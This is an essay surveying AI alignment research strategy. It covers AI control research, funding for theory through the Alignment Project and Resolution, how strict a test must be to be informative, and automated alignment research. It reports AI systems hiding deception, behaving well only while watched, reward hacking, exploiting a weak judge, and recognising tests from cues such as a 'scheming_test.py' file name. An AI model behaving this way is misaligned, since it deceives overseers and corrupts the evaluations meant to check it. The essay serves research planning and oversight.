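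Research on AI control, which tries to limit the damage a misaligned model can do, is a clearer case of imitation. One commenter on *What just happened?* thinks that Redwood Research took up control for reasons specific to its position, and that many junior researchers copied the work without understanding those reasons. In the commenter's view, small grants and short training programmes made this worse, because newcomers had to start building something by about the third day when they might have done better to read for six weeks. This is one person's impression, but the same time pressure would favour any proposal with an experiment ready to run, such as weak-to-strong generalization.

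Research on a popular topic can also seem to make progress when it has contributed little. *Safetywashing* tested whether models' scores on safety benchmarks rise with their general capabilities. In another comment, a co-author of the paper said the two were highly correlated for about half of the benchmarks, including those that measure how well models match human preferences. Scores on such a benchmark could improve every year simply because models were becoming more capable. The co-author concluded that popularity and AI companies often set safety priorities, but the correlations don't show why anyone chose a topic. Yearly counts of papers by topic would be better evidence, especially if researchers compared how the counts changed after a new model made an experiment possible and after a famous lab endorsed the topic.

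### Paying for theory

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, said in the same discussion that staying out of the mainstream made it harder for the group to keep people and get funding. In early 2023 the group identified several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem. It chose not to write about them and continued its theoretical work on agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says the group might have grown if it had pursued the language model ideas. Its funding increased in 2026.

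Larger funders have begun to support theory too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched its fund for independent research with more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has since grown to £27 million, and its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

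One project brings in the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale. Feasibility was one of the criteria for the shortlist, so even this fund somewhat favours tractable ideas.

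Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. AI companies are therefore paying for some of the theory that their own researchers don't do.

A much larger grant followed in 2026. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the theory group Timaeus had founded a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon became Resolution. Resolution argued in its launch announcement that, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the labs' experiments are unlikely to provide confidence that things will go well.

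A month later the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed \$160 million to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, \$108 million is a base grant, and the other \$52 million depends on hiring and on how much compute Resolution needs. The base grant alone is three times the size of the whole Alignment Project, which is worth about \$36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

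Resolution plans to spend much of the money on automating research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a program can check whether a proof is correct and so give an AI system a reliable reward. This could make theory much faster, but it would not speed up checking a proof's assumptions against real systems. Irving would count it as a success if theorists discovered an obstacle to alignment, or showed in a toy setting that one algorithm works and another fails.

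Coefficient Giving's decision to fund Resolution has therefore changed the prospects for theory more than years of argument did. But Resolution has no other funder so far. Some of its founders were also already working on alignment theory, so part of the grant moves existing researchers to a new employer. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but cannot match the shares that leading labs offer, and skilled people may now be scarcer than money.

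RESI, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works on safety by design, the subject of only two of the 80 lab papers. It hopes to bring in experts from other fields, and its founders include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. RESI compares AI safety to early cryptography, when people repeatedly broke and patched codes. Modern cryptographers instead defined security precisely and built methods that met the definition under stated assumptions.

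RESI also argues that companies would have a commercial incentive to adopt a method that provided stronger assurance of safety without making their models less useful, because safety concerns already delay the release of some leading models.

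## What the record implies for choosing research

Funders and researchers have to choose between proposals before anyone knows which ones work. A test helps them choose only if a proposal that doesn't work is likely to fail it.

Suppose a proposal has a 30% chance of working on superhuman systems, and a proposal that works would pass a certain experiment 90% of the time. If proposals that don't work also pass 70% of the time, the chance that this one works, given that it passed, is

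$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36.$$

Passing the easy test raises the estimated chance that a proposal is good by only six points. Passing a stricter test, which bad proposals pass only 20% of the time, would raise it to about 66%. Failing either test is informative, lowering the chance to 12.5% on the easy test and about 5% on the strict one.

Debates about a story hidden from the judge are an easy test because a quotation can often settle them. The experiment with Alice's opinions was a stricter test because a probe that tracked someone's beliefs instead of the truth was bound to fail.

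Repeating an easy test may not help much. Ten independent passes would raise the chance that a proposal works from 30% to about 84%. But if the ten experiments share a weakness, so that whatever passes one passes them all, ten passes would raise it only to 36%, the same as a single pass.

### Why a safe result can mislead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers crash test cars and learn roughly what would happen on the road. If they miss a fault, it usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why tests of AI may be less reliable.

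An AI system may hide what it does, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong did when he seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping programme. If researchers change a system's training and then catch it lying less often, it may have become more honest, better at lying, or better at judging when it would get caught.

An AI system may also behave well only while people are in charge. Nobody can safely test this by giving a system a real chance to take control, and a system that recognizes a simulated chance may behave differently when it gets a real one.

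Karnofsky also worried that existing systems were too weak to show the behaviour that matters, so that studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. This problem has eased now that researchers have real examples of deception to study, such as the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test. But more capable models are better at hiding deception.

Systems far more capable than people may be very unfamiliar to us, and a method that works on human-level AI could then fail on them without any visible sign.

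All four problems make a bad proposal more likely to pass. Researchers can make their tests stricter by training models to deceive, which Karnofsky favours, or by auditing a random sample of a model's answers with much more effort than usual.

### Preparing for a system nobody has built

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a similar difficulty. Researchers need concrete work they can do now that will be useful in a world AI has already transformed. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers must therefore "buy the future", meaning find some way to simulate it. They can study the strongest available models, design small experiments around an obstacle they expect, or write a mathematical model of a system that does not exist yet.

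The case for using the strongest models is that they are the closest thing to a superhuman system and include details that a theorist might wrongly leave out. Irving recalls Dario Amodei arguing at OpenAI, in about 2018, that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Recent work at OpenAI, which Irving mentions, gives this some support, because training on good behaviour in some areas improved it in others.

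Irving trusts this kind of generalisation less, partly because of Sparrow, the DeepMind chatbot he worked on. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after some training on poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. Developers can notice and fix faults like this, and the chance to do so repeatedly is one of the main advantages of working with real models. But Irving points out that the labs have tried very hard to eliminate reward hacking and their released models still do it.

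Researchers can make a small experiment a strict test by designing it so that a bad method fails. Small experiments can also be cheap, like Barnes's debates between people. Irving would like to train a small model along many different paths, saving perhaps a thousand versions, to map the points where training can turn towards good or bad behaviour. Researchers could then see which training methods keep the model on a good path.

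Knowing which obstacle to look for is difficult. In one experiment Irving describes, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, and the model began to praise dictators. It's hard to see how anyone could have designed a test for that effect before knowing about it.

Theory can address systems more capable than any that researchers can now experiment on. Irving suggests describing a superintelligent system as a large collection of superhuman rules of thumb, then asking whether an oversight method would still work on it. He says no method now in use can be shown to work at that scale, even in a toy setting. Experiments on weaker models could not have established that conclusion.

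Irving has a doctorate in computational physics and draws hope from that field. Engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without a theory of its atoms, so theorists may be able to describe how AI systems learn without modelling every detail of today's networks. But engineers could check their theory against real beams.

Yudkowsky doubts that evidence from weaker systems will apply at all to the first system able to overpower people, because no earlier system will have had that ability. He adds that people may not get a chance to learn from a mistake. Irving partly agrees, saying that alignment researchers may get only one attempt at superintelligence.

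Researchers may also have little time to study systems near human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote for MIRI, gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The statement predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was more or less beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to a transcript by gustaf (2026).

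Language models have given researchers more time than Go programs did, because the models surpassed people at some tasks while remaining worse at others. Irving finds this somewhat reassuring, but less than most people at the labs do.

Different evidence should change people's minds about each approach:

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Study the strongest models | Methods developed on one generation keep working on the next | A method that worked for several generations suddenly fails |
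| Design small experiments around an obstacle | The obstacle later appears in frontier models, and the same remedy works | Obstacles found in small systems keep disappearing in larger ones |
| Use theory | A theorem predicts which of two training methods will fail, and experiments confirm it | The theorem's assumptions keep failing in real networks |
| Doubt that the evidence carries over | Models change in ways nobody predicted as they surpass people at particular tasks | Researchers repeatedly predict how the next generation will behave, including where it surpasses people |

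A weak-to-strong method that worked in small experiments did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, which is a reason not to rely on small experiments alone. But theorists had long expected models to exploit a weak judge, and DeepMind's maths solver exploited one.

No experiment could fully resolve Yudkowsky's doubt, because researchers would have to run it on a weaker system than the one he worries about. It is therefore a better argument against building such a system than for choosing one kind of research over another.

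### Work that companies will not do anyway

People who agree about the evidence may still make different choices, because the value of a project also depends on who else would do it. Irving thinks many, but not all, safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because one more person makes a bigger difference there.

The same argument applies to money. Suppose one grant would pay for work on human feedback that has a 20% chance of producing a useful result, but there is a 90% chance that a company would do the same work anyway. Another grant would pay for theoretical work with only a 5% chance of success, which a company has a 10% chance of doing. The chance that each grant leads to a result we would otherwise not have is

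$$0.20 \times 0.10 = 2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \times 0.90 = 4.5\%.$$

The theoretical work is less likely to succeed, but the grant for it adds more than twice as much. Irving makes this kind of argument for Resolution's theoretical work, which is a very different bet from the labs' experiments.

However, people may neglect a subject because it is unpromising. If the theoretical work had a 2% chance of success instead of 5%, its grant would add only 1.8%, slightly less than the grant for human feedback. Nobody can estimate such small chances accurately, so a funder who looks only for neglected work could easily fund bad ideas.

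Finding out why earlier researchers stopped can reduce this risk. Turner abandoned impact measures after deciding that they would not help to align very powerful AI, and a funder would need an answer to that objection before reviving them. Ought stopped its experiments on dividing up questions partly because the models available then could not do the work. Better models have removed much of that obstacle, so past neglect of the approach is now a weaker reason to avoid it.

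### When AI systems do the research

In his introduction to an interview with Christiano, Patel describes the hope that AI systems will themselves work out how to control superintelligence. Current AI systems already make some kinds of alignment research much less work.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme that used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in small models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards.

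Five copies of Claude worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, invented training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on one GPU. They could see their scores and one another's results, but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark secret to check whether the improvements carried over to it.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. On the secret benchmark, the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also did better than no training.

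For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea did not improve Claude's results.

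The comparison favoured Claude, because the people could not see their results and try again, while Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work so that people choose what to measure, Claude searches for methods, and people refine the promising ones.

All ten winning methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The experiment's safeguard against such losses did not exclude these methods because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only larger drops.

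In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could choose only the training data. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can help align the next, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

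All of this depended on failures that a program could score. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with scalable oversight and ELK, which they call hard to supervise. A version of the paper with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to such open-ended research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that people can judge some research by whether a score goes up, and much of the rest by running more experiments, as they do in biology or physics. But they can judge what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. The difference matters, he argues, because people have a poor record of settling disagreements that way.

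Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include the 2018 papers on debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Researchers tested parts of these ideas on language models only years later. In 2018, an automated researcher rewarded for raising scores would have had no reason to propose any of these ideas.

Carlsmith still thinks automating experiments would help, because AI systems could run huge numbers of trials to find better ways of judging conceptual work. But those methods may have limits. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it.

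Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that AI companies will automate experiments anyway, because the same skills help them build more capable models. People who care about alignment should therefore concentrate on the neglected work those experiments will need, especially better ways to measure alignment. If developers become better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment, raising scores on the best available measure could make their systems less safe.

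Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and two colleagues argue that AIs doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe without intending to. If training rewards these AIs for work that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some may be errors that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

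Ten papers may each suggest that a new model is safe, but combining their results won't correct a mistaken assumption they all share. Such a shared mistake is more likely when copies of one AI system wrote all ten. Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments corrected them, but a developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

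Irving's plan to automate theory partly addresses his own warning, since a program can catch false proofs. But deciding which theorems are worth proving is hard to supervise in just the way Bowkis and colleagues describe.

They also suggest ways to test how serious the danger is. Researchers could give an AI system the notes from a project completed after its training data ends and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. Or one team could have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, but the share that reviewers miss would still give funders a rough measure of how often bad research passes review, which they now have to guess.
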